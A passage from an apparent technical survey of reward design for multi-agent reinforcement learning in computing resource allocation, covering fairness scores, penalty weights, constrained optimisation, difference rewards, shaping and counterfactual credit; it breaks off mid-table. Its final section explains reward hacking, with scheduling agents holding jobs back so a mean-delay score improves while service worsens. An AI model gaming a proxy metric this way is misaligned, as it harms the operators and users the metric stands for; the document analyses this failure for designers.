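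Which allocation scores best can depend on how the service is summarised. Suppose ten jobs each need 100 units of work, and a scheduler can set their processing rates in one of three ways.

| | Allocation A | Allocation B | Allocation C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of each of the first nine jobs | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | |
| Rate of the tenth job | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | |
| Total rate | 225.5 | 185 | 125 | A |
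| Sum of the logarithms of the rates | 28.3 | 28.6 | 25.3 | B |
| Average completion time (seconds) | 23.6 | 6.5 | 8 | B |
| Time within which 90% of jobs finish (seconds) | 4 | 5 | 8 | A |
| Longest completion time (seconds) | 200 | 20 | 8 | C |

A scores better on the 90th percentile, though its tenth job takes 200 seconds, and it would still score better if that job took a day. A percentile is also awkward as a reward because it describes a batch of jobs, so the agent can't learn its value until many of them have finished. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggest basing a reward on the 90th percentile of measured durations, but their experiments covered only average completion time and the time to finish a whole batch.

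Network researchers often use a family of scores with an adjustable amount of fairness. If job $i$ has rate $x_i$, the alpha-fair score is

$$U_\alpha(x) = \sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \sum_i \ln x_i.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the score is the total rate, so A scores highest. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is the sum of the logarithms, and doubling a slow job's rate counts as much as doubling a fast one's. When $\alpha$ is 2, the score is minus the sum of $1/x_i$. If the jobs are the same size, this ranks allocations by average completion time. B scores highest in both cases. C overtakes B when $\alpha$ is a little above 3, and as $\alpha$ grows further, only the slowest job matters. Unlike the variance, the score rises whenever any job's rate rises, so only slowing some jobs down to match the others never improves it. The operator still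 has to choose $\alpha$, and so decide how much speed to give up for the slowest job.

### How weights set an exchange rate

Most allocators have several goals, and designers usually combine them in a weighted sum. The weights determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for a gain in another. For example, a service might receive 10,000 requests an hour and use servers that cost \$1 an hour each, with a reward that subtracts the cost of the servers and a fixed penalty for each late request.

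| Servers | Late requests an hour | Total at 0.5 cents each | Total at 1 cent each | Total at 2 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | \$7.00 | \$10.00 | \$16.00 |
| 5 | 250 | \$6.25 | \$7.50 | \$10.00 |
| 6 | 100 | \$6.50 | \$7.00 | \$8.00 |
| 7 | 40 | \$7.20 | \$7.40 | \$7.80 |
| 8 | 15 | \$8.08 | \$8.15 | \$8.30 |

At 2 cents each, 50 late requests cost as much as one server. The best policy runs seven servers, because removing the eighth adds only 25 late requests, while removing the seventh would add another 60. At half a cent each, 200 late requests cost as much as one server, and the best policy runs five servers with 250 late requests an hour.

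If the service's target (its SLO) is for 99% of requests to finish on time, up to 100 requests an hour can be late, and meeting the target takes six servers. Any penalty between about 0.67 and 1.67 cents results in six servers. A lower penalty results in too few servers to meet the SLO, and a higher one adds the cost of a server that the SLO doesn't require. But the right range depends on how many requests would be late with each number of servers, which the operator may not know and which changes with traffic.

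Designers often find the weights by trial and error. *Learning to Remember* uses a weight of 0.55 for SLO compliance, chosen by repeated manual tuning, and splits the rest among processor efficiency, completed requests and stability. Varying the SLO weight changed the agent's average reward by 0.449, compared with 0.055 for the stability weight. These figures partly reflect the formula itself, since changing a weight changes the reward even if the agent behaves as before.

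*A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy for Distributed Stream Processing Applications* (2026) calculates the reward by adding seven terms and limiting the total to between −6 and 2.5. The SLO term can fall to −5, while the penalty for needless changes never exceeds 0.05. The limits stop one very bad interval from dominating training, but once the total reaches −6, a worse outage doesn't reduce the reward any further.

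### How a bonus changes the penalties

Weights can also have effects their designer didn't intend. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) studied simulated systems small enough to solve exactly, so it could measure how far each reward's policy was from the best possible one. In the smallest system, two nearby servers handle critical tasks with a limit of 50 milliseconds and analytics tasks with a limit of 90. A distant cloud can take the overflow but always misses both limits. The operator considers a late critical task five times as bad as a late analytics task, so the penalties are 10 for critical tasks and 2 for analytics.

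The reward also includes a bonus of 1 for each task that finishes on time. A late task therefore lowers the reward by its penalty plus the lost bonus, which is 11 for a critical task and 3 for an analytics task. This reduces the ratio between them from 5 to about 3.7. As a result, even a perfect learner would have a cost 1.0% above the optimum in this system, and 10.4% above it in a larger system with three classes of task. Removing the bonus corrects this, as does choosing penalties that have the right ratio once the bonus is added, such as 10.67 and 1.33. With the adjusted penalties, a perfect learner came within 0.13% of the optimum in all four systems.

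Giving every late task the same penalty did much more damage. Agents trained by PPO with a penalty of 6 for every late task missed the limit for 11.3% of critical tasks, compared with 2.9% for agents trained with penalties of 10 and 2. But the agents trained with the single penalty had fewer late tasks overall, 5.8% against 8.7%, so someone using a dashboard that only counted late tasks would have chosen the worse policy.

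In the smallest system, PPO agents with separate penalties for each class came within 9% to 11% of the optimum. In the larger systems they were 41% to 76% above it, and correcting for the bonus made no statistically significant difference. Once the penalties roughly matched the operator's priorities, imperfect learning mattered more than the exact weights.

### Limits instead of penalties

An operator who knows the acceptable number of late requests, but not their price, can state the number as a limit. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary single-agent learning problem with limits of this kind:

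$$\max_\pi\ V^r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{c_j}(\pi) \le d_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, k.$$

Here $V^r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $V^{c_j}(\pi)$ is the expected total of some cost, such as late requests, and $d_j$ is its limit. The usual method attaches a price $\lambda_j \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V^r(\pi) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j\big(d_j - V^{c_j}(\pi)\big).$$

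For fixed prices, this is just a weighted sum. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the prices during training. It measures the costs under the current policy and applies

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \eta\,(\hat V^{c_j} - d_j)\big),$$

where $\hat V^{c_j}$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. In the server example, suppose the limit is 100 late requests an hour and the price starts at half a cent. The policy runs five servers and exceeds the limit by 150, so the price rises. Once it passes 0.67 cents, the policy switches to six servers and meets the limit exactly, and the price stops changing.

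If the limit were 150, the price would settle at 0.67 cents, where five and six servers cost the same. The best policy would run five servers in a third of the hours and six in the rest. Earlier work had proved that, for a single agent, the right price always gives the same value as the original constrained problem. This property, called strong duality, relies on the agent being able to mix policies at random.

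### Several agents under one limit

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that strong duality can fail when several agents share a limit. In its example, two agents receive the same reward, which is 3 if both choose the first action, 4 if both choose the second, and 2 if they differ. Both choosing the second action incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

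The agents do best when each independently chooses the second action with a probability of about 0.71. They then choose it together half the time, which meets the limit, and the expected reward is 3.09. A central controller could toss one coin for both agents and earn 3.5, but independent agents have no shared coin and sometimes choose different actions.

The best price in this game is 1. At that price, the priced value is the same whether both agents choose the first action or both choose the second, and it is higher than the mixture's. An algorithm that relies on prices may therefore return either the safe policy, with a reward of 3, or the policy that breaks the limit every time. Alatur and colleagues also give a variant in which strong duality holds but the prices can still lead to a policy that breaks the limit or is not a Nash equilibrium.

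Their own algorithm avoids shared prices. The agents start from a joint policy that meets every limit. In each round, each agent finds its best policy within the limits while the others' policies stay fixed, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. Every switch raises the potential function by more than $\epsilon/2$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $n$ agents acting for $H$ steps can raise the potential by at most $nH$, so after at most $2nH/\epsilon$ rounds, no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching alone without breaking a limit. For eight agents, two steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the maximum is 320 rounds.

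Alatur and colleagues also bounded how much experience agents need when they don't know how their actions change the system. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 8 if the agents can query a simulator for any state and action, and by 32 if they must explore a running system without breaking the limit.

They tested the algorithm with known rules on two small problems. In the first, two agents crossing a 4-by-4 grid kept their expected number of collisions at the limit of 0.1, whereas one policy obtained from the price method always produced a collision. The second adapted the eight-agent game of Leonardos and colleagues, with a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost of crowding. As described, this test can't show whether the algorithm enforces the limit. The cost arises only if the system starts in its unsafe state, which happens half the time, so no policy could exceed 0.5.

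Taking turns requires coordination that independent learners may not have. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) developed a method that works without this coordination. Each agent uses only the shared state and its own actions and rewards. They proved that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium under technical conditions on the constraints.

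### Why an average limit can fail at the peak

These guarantees all concern expected costs. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests an hour for 20 hours a day, and 0.1% of them are late. In the other four, busy hours, it gets 40,000 requests an hour, and 2% are late. Over the day, 3,400 of 360,000 requests are late, or 0.94%. The service therefore meets a 1% limit, even though the share of late requests is twice that in the busy hours.

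A Lagrange multiplier based on the daily total will not rise in this case. The policy reduces late requests where that is easiest, and it may be unable to reduce them at the peak, when every server is already busy. The operator can set a separate limit for busy hours, with its own multiplier. But if no policy can meet that limit with the available hardware, the multiplier will keep rising without solving the problem.

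A limit can also be conditional. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent on rules of the form "if region A receives more than a certain amount, region B must receive at least a minimum". Their scenarios involve medical supplies and pesticide rather than computing. Both halves of each rule refer to expected totals, so such a rule wouldn't guarantee good service at a particular busy moment.

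### Setting the weights automatically

Several recent systems adjust the weights during training. In SLA-MORL, which allocates processors to machine-learning jobs, the weights start at 0.6 for time, 0.1 for cost and 0.3 for utilisation if the user prioritises speed. When a job misses a target, the system adds half the severity of the violation to that goal's weight and rescales all three. If a job misses its cost target with a severity of 0.8, the weights become about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, so time counts 1.2 times as much as cost instead of six times.

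People still choose the starting weights, the targets and the strength of the adjustment. The evidence that the method works is weak. One table in the paper lists the average reduction in training time as 63.7%, compared with 33.4% for a fixed allocation, but another table lists the same two figures as 67.2% and 48.7%. The text also contains a leftover notice from a chatbot that its responses should be double-checked.

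*A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (Filippini, 2026) uses a second learning agent to choose the weights. The first agent decides how many copies of a program to run. It trains for 15,000 iterations with a fixed weight on rejected requests, and then the second agent uses the average cost and rejection rate to pick a new weight. Because the weight is fixed during each round, the first agent doesn't have to learn while its reward is changing.

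In a simulation with one program, up to ten copies and a load that rose and fell smoothly, the weight settled between 0.8 and 0.9 and the rejection rate approached its 5% limit. Filippini set that limit and the cost of each copy by hand, and checked only the average rejection rate. The second agent chose a single weight in steps of 0.01, so a person could have tried all 100 or so values. Filippini leaves comparisons with other ways of choosing weights to future work.

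Automatic adjustment can also make a sensible reward worse. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a design by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy that raises a class's penalty whenever more than 5% of its recent tasks are late. No policy in their smallest system could meet that target for both classes, so both penalties rose. By the end of training, the penalty for a late critical task was only 1.5 to 2 times that for a late analytics task, instead of five times. The resulting policies were 38% to 58% above the optimum, compared with 11% for fixed penalties of 10 and 2. This is not an exact replication, because Golla and colleagues had to choose some settings that the original paper omits.

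They also tried a Lagrangian method with targets taken from the exact optimum, so they knew the targets were reachable. It did no better than fixed penalties for each class. An operator of a real system wouldn't normally know the optimum and would have to find reachable targets some other way.

Language models can now write the reward function. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes between models that judge an agent's actions directly and models that write a reward function from a description of the task. LARGE, the system in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), takes the second approach. One language-model agent summarises the network's measurements, another proposes a reward function, and a third turns the proposal into code and checks that the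 simulator provides every variable the code needs. The agents revise the function until goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, reaches a preset target. Someone still has to choose goodput as the goal and set the target, and a network could reach that target while serving some users slowly.

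## Dividing a system goal among agents

Even when an operator has a score for the whole system, each agent needs its own reward. The simplest choices are to score each agent on its own jobs or to give every agent the system's score. Both can fail even if the system's score measures exactly what the operator wants.

### Selfish agents and noisy rewards

A local reward depends only on an agent's own part of the system. In the two-server case, it is the negative of the delay of the agent's own job, so agents keep moving to server B after reaching the best split, even though each further move raises the total delay.

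A team reward of minus the total delay wouldn't increase with those moves, but it makes learning slow. Suppose each of the other nine agents chooses B with probability 0.2. Choosing B instead of A would then let the tenth agent cut the total delay by 5.4 units on average. But if it stays on A, the others' random choices make the total vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 7.2 units, so the agent learns very little from a few rounds.

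Suppose the operator runs ten separate pairs of servers with 100 agents in total, and rewards every agent based on the total delay across the pairs. Each agent's effect is still 5.4 units, but the noise grows to about 23 units, so averaging it out takes roughly ten times as many rounds.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, turned these two faults into tests for a reward. Let $z$ describe what all the agents do, let $G(z)$ be the system's score, and let $g_i(z)$ be the reward of agent $i$. The rewards are "factored", or aligned with the system goal, if for every agent

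$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

whenever $z$ and $z'$ differ only in what agent $i$ does. An agent that raises its own reward by changing its own behaviour then never lowers the system's score. The team reward passes this test trivially, and the local reward fails it at the sixth job on B.

Even when the agents' rewards add up to the system's score, an agent that improves its own reward can make the score worse. The ten individual delays add up to the total delay, so any change that shortens all of them also shortens the total. But agents change their behaviour separately, and one agent can shorten its own delay while lengthening the others' delays by a larger amount.

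The other test, "learnability", compares how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own behaviour and to everyone else's:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial z_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial z_{-i} \rVert},$$

where $z_{-i}$ is the behaviour of all the agents except $i$. This is a signal-to-noise ratio. For a team reward it usually falls as the system grows, as in the example with ten pairs of servers.

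### The difference reward

The difference reward does well on both tests. It is the system's score minus the score the system would have had without the agent:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s own action, so if only agent $i$ changes its behaviour, $D_i$ and $G$ change by the same amount. This makes the rewards factored. Much of the other agents' influence appears in both terms and cancels, so $D_i$ is also less noisy than $G$.

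In the two-server case, suppose $n$ jobs are on B and one of them belongs to agent $i$. Without that job, the delay on A stays at $10(10-n)$ and the delay on B falls from $n^2$ to $(n-1)^2$. The agent's charge is therefore

$$n^2 - (n-1)^2 = 2n - 1.$$

This is the agent's own delay, $n$, plus the one unit it adds to each of the other $n-1$ jobs. An agent on A delays no other job, so its charge is its own delay of 10 units.

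| Jobs on B | Own delay on B | Delay added to others | Charge on B | Charge on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 |

The charge on B passes A's 10 units at the sixth job, so the agents stop at the best split.

The new reward is also less noisy. In the earlier example, where each of the other nine agents chooses B with a probability of 0.2, an agent on A now receives exactly −10 in every round. If it chooses B, its reward has a standard deviation of 2.4 units, compared with about 4.9 under the team reward. Adding nine more pairs of servers would not affect the new reward, because their delays cancel.

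The difference reward also removes the mismatch between a congestion game's potential function and its total delay. In a game where each agent decides only once, difference rewards make the total delay the potential function, so any move by one agent that improves its own reward also lowers the total delay.

The agents can still fail to reach the best allocation if an improvement requires two of them to change tasks at the same time. Suppose tasks X and Y are worth 1 point each. Agent 1 can do either task, while agent 2 can only do X or stay idle. If agent 1 does X and agent 2 stays idle, neither can raise the team's score by changing alone. The score is 1, but it would be 2 if agent 1 did Y and agent 2 did X.

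*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits this kind of loss for tasks with diminishing returns, where overlapping contributions add less and less. It proves that difference rewards give an unbiased estimate of how the expected team score responds to each agent's probabilities. A simplified learner that adjusts those probabilities directly is then guaranteed at least half the best possible score, the same fraction as in the example with X and Y, provided conditions change slowly. This guarantee doesn't extend to the neural networks in the paper's experiments, though they outperformed learners with a shared reward at covering an area and tracking targets. The guarantee also requires that an extra agent never lowers the team's score, which rules out servers that work worse when overloaded.

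### Congestion tolls

Economists use a similar calculation to set road tolls. A driver already bears the cost of their own travel time, so an efficient toll adds the delay that the driver causes to others. On server B, that toll is $n-1$. For traffic that can be split into very small parts, with load $x$ and delay $c(x)$, the full charge becomes

$$c(x) + x\,c'(x).$$

On B this charge is $2x$, which equals A's charge of 10 at $x=5$, the same split as before. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses the negative of this charge, summed over a route's links, as the reward for an agent that recommends routes to drivers.

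Tumer and Lawson compare the difference reward to the tolls proposed by the economist William Vickrey. When a designer owns all the agents, the toll is only a number in the training program. The charges do not have to add up to the total delay. At the best split in the two-server case, they add up to 95 units, while the total delay is 75.

A designer also has to decide whose delay to count. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), one reward penalized each self-driving car for its effect on other self-driving cars, and another penalized it for its effect on all drivers. Both gave the self-driving cars similar travel times, shorter than without the penalty, and helped them converge faster. But a reward that counts only one group's delay doesn't discourage agents from shifting delay onto the other group. *Collective Autonomous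 Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) addresses this by rerunning a simulation without a given car and comparing the travel times of all vehicles.

### A crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a bar-attendance problem. Each week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights. A night with $x$ visitors scored $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors and almost zero when the bar is packed. The system's score was the sum over the seven nights. One could read the nights as servers that each get the most work done with six jobs.

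With so many agents, the best arrangement is to put six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a typical run, agents with difference rewards had found this arrangement by week 2,000, with an average score of 13.05. Agents with a team reward had reached only 6.01 by then, and took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long.

The third reward divided each night's score equally among its visitors. These rewards added up to the system's score, but the agents spread themselves evenly across the nights, at about 24 a night. Every night was overcrowded, and the score was only 3.25.

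In the highest-scoring arrangement, 132 of the 168 agents end up on a bad night, because the score does not measure how visitors are divided between good and bad nights. The difference reward makes agents better at pursuing the system's score, so any flaw in that score also affects their behavior.

### Two hundred agents scheduling jobs

Tumer and Lawson's 2003 job-scheduling simulation was closer to a real computing system. It had 50 servers in a ring with some random extra links. Each server had a processing speed and a second resource, such as memory, and every job needed some of each. A server ran one job at a time. If the job at the front of its queue needed more memory than the server had, the server sat idle until an agent sent the job to a neighbour.

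Four agents worked at each server, each responsible for jobs with a different combination of high and low needs. An agent kept its routing probabilities fixed for 400 time steps and then received a reward. It used random probabilities for the first 100 such periods, then began to favour probabilities close to those that had earned high rewards, giving more weight to recent periods.

The system's score was the share of arriving jobs that the servers processed, weighted by importance. The difference reward counted only the processed jobs that the agent had handled, as a share of all jobs that arrived in the system. The local reward counted the same jobs as a share of those the agent had handled. An agent that handled ten jobs, of which the servers processed eight, would score 0.8 under the local reward. If it handled 20 and the servers processed 12, it would score only 0.6, although four more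 jobs got done.

The researchers varied how often jobs arrived and how much the servers differed. The table shows the percentage of jobs processed at the end of training, averaged over 50 networks.

| Method | Few jobs, similar servers | Few jobs, varied servers | Many jobs, similar servers | Many jobs, varied servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | 93.2 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 19.4 |
| Local reward | 93.2 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 20.2 |
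| Team reward | 94.7 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 19.8 |
| Difference reward | 97.9 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 24.9 |
| Load balancing | 99.7 | 22.5 | 64.5 | 9.7 |
| Estimated optimum | 100 | 100 | 78.1 | 39.5 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's main claims, which are a fourfold gain over load balancing for difference rewards and a marginal one for team rewards. Difference rewards beat load balancing by a factor of about 3.5 at most, and load balancing did slightly better than any learner in the easiest case. Team rewards did worse than load balancing on similar servers but two to three times better on varied ones.

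Load balancing is also a weak baseline for the varied servers, where even random routing beat it, because the version in the study did nothing to clear a job that blocked a queue. Random routing is a better baseline for judging the rewards, since it used the same agents and decisions. Difference rewards still clearly outperformed team rewards against this baseline, closing 27% to 69% of the gap between random routing and the estimated optimum, compared with 2% to 22% for team rewards. The local reward did no better than random routing in three of the four cases.

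### Mixing local and team rewards

A designer who cannot calculate a difference reward can add a local reward to a team reward. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) tested this on simulated networks whose routers split traffic among several paths. The goal was to minimize the load on the busiest link.

The team reward was 1 minus the load on the busiest link in the network, as a fraction of that link's capacity. One local reward used only the links attached to the router, and another used every link the router could send traffic to, however far away. The mixed rewards added one of these local rewards to the team reward. In a further version, the weight on the local part shrank during training. The table shows how many of ten runs converged, with the average load on the busiest link in brackets.

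| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 (77%) | 3 (73%) | 1 (80%) |
| Local, attached links | 5 (80%) | 4 (73%) | 3 (75%) |
| Local, reachable links | 5 (74%) | 5 (62%) | 2 (70%) |
| Team plus attached links | 6 (77%) | 5 (64%) | 5 (72%) |
| Team plus reachable links | 8 (75%) | 9 (68%) | 3 (73%) |
| Team plus attached links, shrinking weight | 7 (70%) | 7 (67%) | 6 (73%) |
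| Team plus reachable links, shrinking weight | 9 (73%) | 9 (73%) | 5 (65%) |

Mixed rewards converged more often than the team reward on every network. With ten runs each, though, a difference of one or two runs means little, and Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Convergence did not always bring lower loads either. On the moderate network, the lowest load came from a purely local reward that converged in only half the runs. Mao and colleagues did not test difference rewards.

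The reward for attached links can favor a split that causes congestion further away. In most of the failed runs with this reward on the simple network, the busiest or least busy link was not attached to the nearest learning router. The reward for reachable links avoids this conflict. If one router changes its split while the others keep theirs fixed, only the load on its reachable links changes. Any increase in the network's worst load must therefore occur on one of those links, so it also lowers the router's local reward.

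Adding the team reward doesn't completely fix the reward for attached links. Suppose a router cuts the load on its busiest attached link from 80% to 60%, but pushes the busiest link in the network from 80% to 90%. The local part rises by 0.2 and the team part falls by 0.1, so the mixed reward rises although the network is worse off. This conflict disappears once the weight on the local part falls below one half, which is a good reason to shrink that weight during training. But the agents' stored experience then mixes old and new rewards, and the researchers found the results sensitive to the amount of stored experience and how fast the weight shrank.

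*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Multi-Resource Allocation via Dynamic Cluster Agreements* (Marino, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixed reward on simulated robots that delivered supplies to several sites. The whole team was rewarded for reducing demand, small groups were rewarded for satisfying a site together, and individual robots were penalized for collisions. In small teams, learners that used local information performed almost as well as a central planner with perfect information, but they fell well behind it with more than 30 robots. The learners had trained in teams of ten, so the larger teams also tested them in unfamiliar conditions.

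### Shaping without moving the equilibria

Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, but a careless hint can change what the agents learn. In one example, researchers gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for every step it stayed balanced. The cyclist learned to ride in circles instead of heading for its destination.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Psi(s)$ that estimates how promising the state is. (This is not the potential function of a congestion game, despite the name.) When the system moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the agent receives the extra reward

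$$F_t = \gamma\,\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t).$$

For example, $\Psi$ could be minus the length of a queue. With no discounting, the agent earns a point as soon as it shortens the queue by one job and loses the point when the queue grows again, so a policy that repeatedly returns to the same queue length earns nothing extra.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Psi(s_T) - \Psi(s_0).$$

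If the designer sets $\Psi$ to zero at the end of each episode, shaping contributes only $-\Psi(s_0)$ to the return, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so each agent's best response to the other agents' policies stays the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. Agents may still end up at a different equilibrium, because shaping affects what they try early on.

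*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines shaping with difference rewards in two ways. The first method keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual score $G(z_{-i})$ as the potential $\Psi$. This method needs no expert knowledge and leaves the team game's equilibria unchanged. The second adds shaping based on a designer's hints to a difference reward.

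They tested both on 100 agents that spread over five sections of a beach, where each section scored highest with seven visitors. Agents did poorly with local rewards, better with team rewards, and better still with difference rewards. Agents that used the counterfactual as $\Psi$ outperformed those with a plain team reward. Agents converged 23.8 times faster with difference rewards and hints than with difference rewards alone.

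That speed-up is less impressive than it sounds because the hints nearly contained the solution. They gave each agent a section to aim for, with seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which is the best possible attendance. A worse set of hints, which drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, reduced the final score.

Difference rewards did not always perform best. In another test, four agents searched a grid for points of interest, and local rewards matched difference rewards on a small grid and beat them on a large one. Devlin and colleagues explain that these agents rarely got in each other's way, so the local reward gave them a clear signal with little downside. A local reward may be good enough on a cluster where agents seldom compete for the same machine.

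### Finding the counterfactual score

To calculate a difference reward, the designer must know what the system would have scored without the agent. A formula gives this score in the two-server case. In a real data centre, the designer usually has to run one extra simulation for each agent, using a simulator that can return to an earlier moment.

Removing an agent may not make sense if the system cannot run without it. In that case, the designer can replace the agent's action with a fixed default. If the default is to run the job on server A, an agent on A receives 0 and an agent on B receives $10-(2n-1)$. Both rewards are 10 units higher than before, so the agent's preferences don't change.

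Another option is to compare the agent's action with the average result of its own policy. Suppose four other jobs are on B and the agent is equally likely to choose either server. Choosing B would add 9 units to the total delay and choosing A would add 10, for an average of 9.5, so the agent receives $+0.5$ for B and $-0.5$ for A.

The comparison also has to use a situation that the rest of the system can handle. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes language-model agents that each write part of a medical report for another agent to combine. Removing one part gives the combining agent an incomplete input that it would not receive in normal use, so the reward partly measures how well that agent handles missing parts.

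Delayed effects are harder to handle. Suppose an agent can rush a job today, which cuts the total delay by 1 unit but leaves the server slow tomorrow and adds 5 units of delay for the other agents. If the difference reward is calculated separately for each day, tomorrow's calculation removes only the agent's action that day. Both terms start from the same slow server, so the 5 units appear in both and cancel. The agent therefore earns 1 unit of reward for a choice that increases the total delay by 4 units.

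Wolpert and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by removing everything that the agent's choices affect at any later time, but a designer would have to know all those effects. Tumer and Lawson emptied their queues after every period, so the effects of an agent's choices couldn't carry over from one reward to the next.

In *Difference rewards policy gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022) give a proof that agents who see the whole state converge to a local optimum when trained with step-by-step difference rewards. The proof assumes that later counterfactual scores don't depend on the agent's present action, which can be false if that action changes the later state. They acknowledge a similar dependence for agents that see only part of the system. Until someone closes this gap, it seems safer to rely on the guarantee only when actions have no lasting effects.

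### Learning the counterfactual

If there is no formula or simulator, the agents can learn to estimate the missing score from experience. The best-known method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), trains a central critic $Q(s,a)$ to predict the team's return from state $s$ and joint action $a$. Agent $i$ receives the credit

$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{c} \pi_i(c)\, Q(s, a_{-i}, c),$$

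where $\pi_i(c)$ is its probability of choosing action $c$, and $a_{-i}$ is what the other agents did. Because the critic predicts the whole future return, this credit could in principle include delayed harm.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives a statistical argument for subtracting a counterfactual score from the team reward. If the score does not depend on the agent's own action, subtracting it leaves the average learning signal unchanged. It also reduces noise if the score is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is. A sufficiently bad estimate of the score can therefore make the signal noisier than the plain team reward would.

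Good estimates are hard to get because they have to cover actions the agent did not take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA's comparison is accurate only if the agent has tried each alternative often enough. A trained agent rarely tries actions with low estimated value, so the critic has little data on them.

Castellini and colleagues made the prediction task easier by training a network to predict the team's immediate reward instead of its whole future return, so training only requires fitting recorded rewards. In two small grid worlds with three, five and eight agents, this method outperformed COMA and came close to the results with exact difference rewards. Its predictions were also more accurate in most cases. But on the task where agents rarely conflicted, ordinary policy gradients with a team reward did almost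 as well, and on the other task the advantage shrank as the researchers added agents.

Moghaddasi (2026) checked learned credit more directly in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight simulated firefighting agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) each chose among 20 actions as a fire spread at random. The simulator could return to any moment and replay it with the same random events but a different action by one agent, so any difference between the two replays came from that change. The equivalent in a data centre would be to replay the same job arrivals.

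The difference reward used in training measured how much burning an agent's work prevented within one step. With the same learning algorithm and eight random seeds, it lowered a score for how much of the map burned and for how long from 26.6% under a team reward to 20.9%. It beat both the team reward and a local reward for fighting nearby fire in all eight paired runs. However, it did not penalize a ground crew whose position blocked an aircraft's water drop.

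Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the team reward. Moghaddasi examined four trained critics, which explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the effect measured by replaying each action to the end of the episode. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these have very different abilities.

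A critic can predict well and still assign bad credit because credit is a small difference between two large numbers. In the two-server case, moving one job away from the best split raises the total delay from 75 units to 76. A 3-unit error in the critic's prediction is only 4% of the total, but it is three times the effect the critic needs to detect.

Moghaddasi replayed each action 256 times for one critic, but the results were still too noisy to rank an agent's 20 actions.

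## When the reward rises and the service gets worse

Accurate credit assignment helps agents raise the system's score, but the operator benefits only if a higher score means better service. If it doesn't, agents do more damage the better they learn. The score is a proxy for good service, and when optimising it further makes service worse, the problem is called proxy failure or reward hacking.

### Jobs that never run

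Suppose the ten agents in the two-server case can hold a job back instead of sending it to A or B. Their team reward is minus the mean delay of the jobs that the servers process. This reward is sensible as long as every job runs, because the mean is then the total delay divided by ten. At the best split, the mean is 7.5 units. But if nine agents hold their jobs back and the tenth uses B, the mean falls to 1 unit while nine jobs go unserved.

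The agents can get there in small steps. Suppose they all start on A, and at each step one agent makes the change that lowers the mean most. To track the system goal, suppose also that the operator loses 20 units for each job held back.

| Jobs on A | Jobs on B | Jobs held back | Mean delay of served jobs | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
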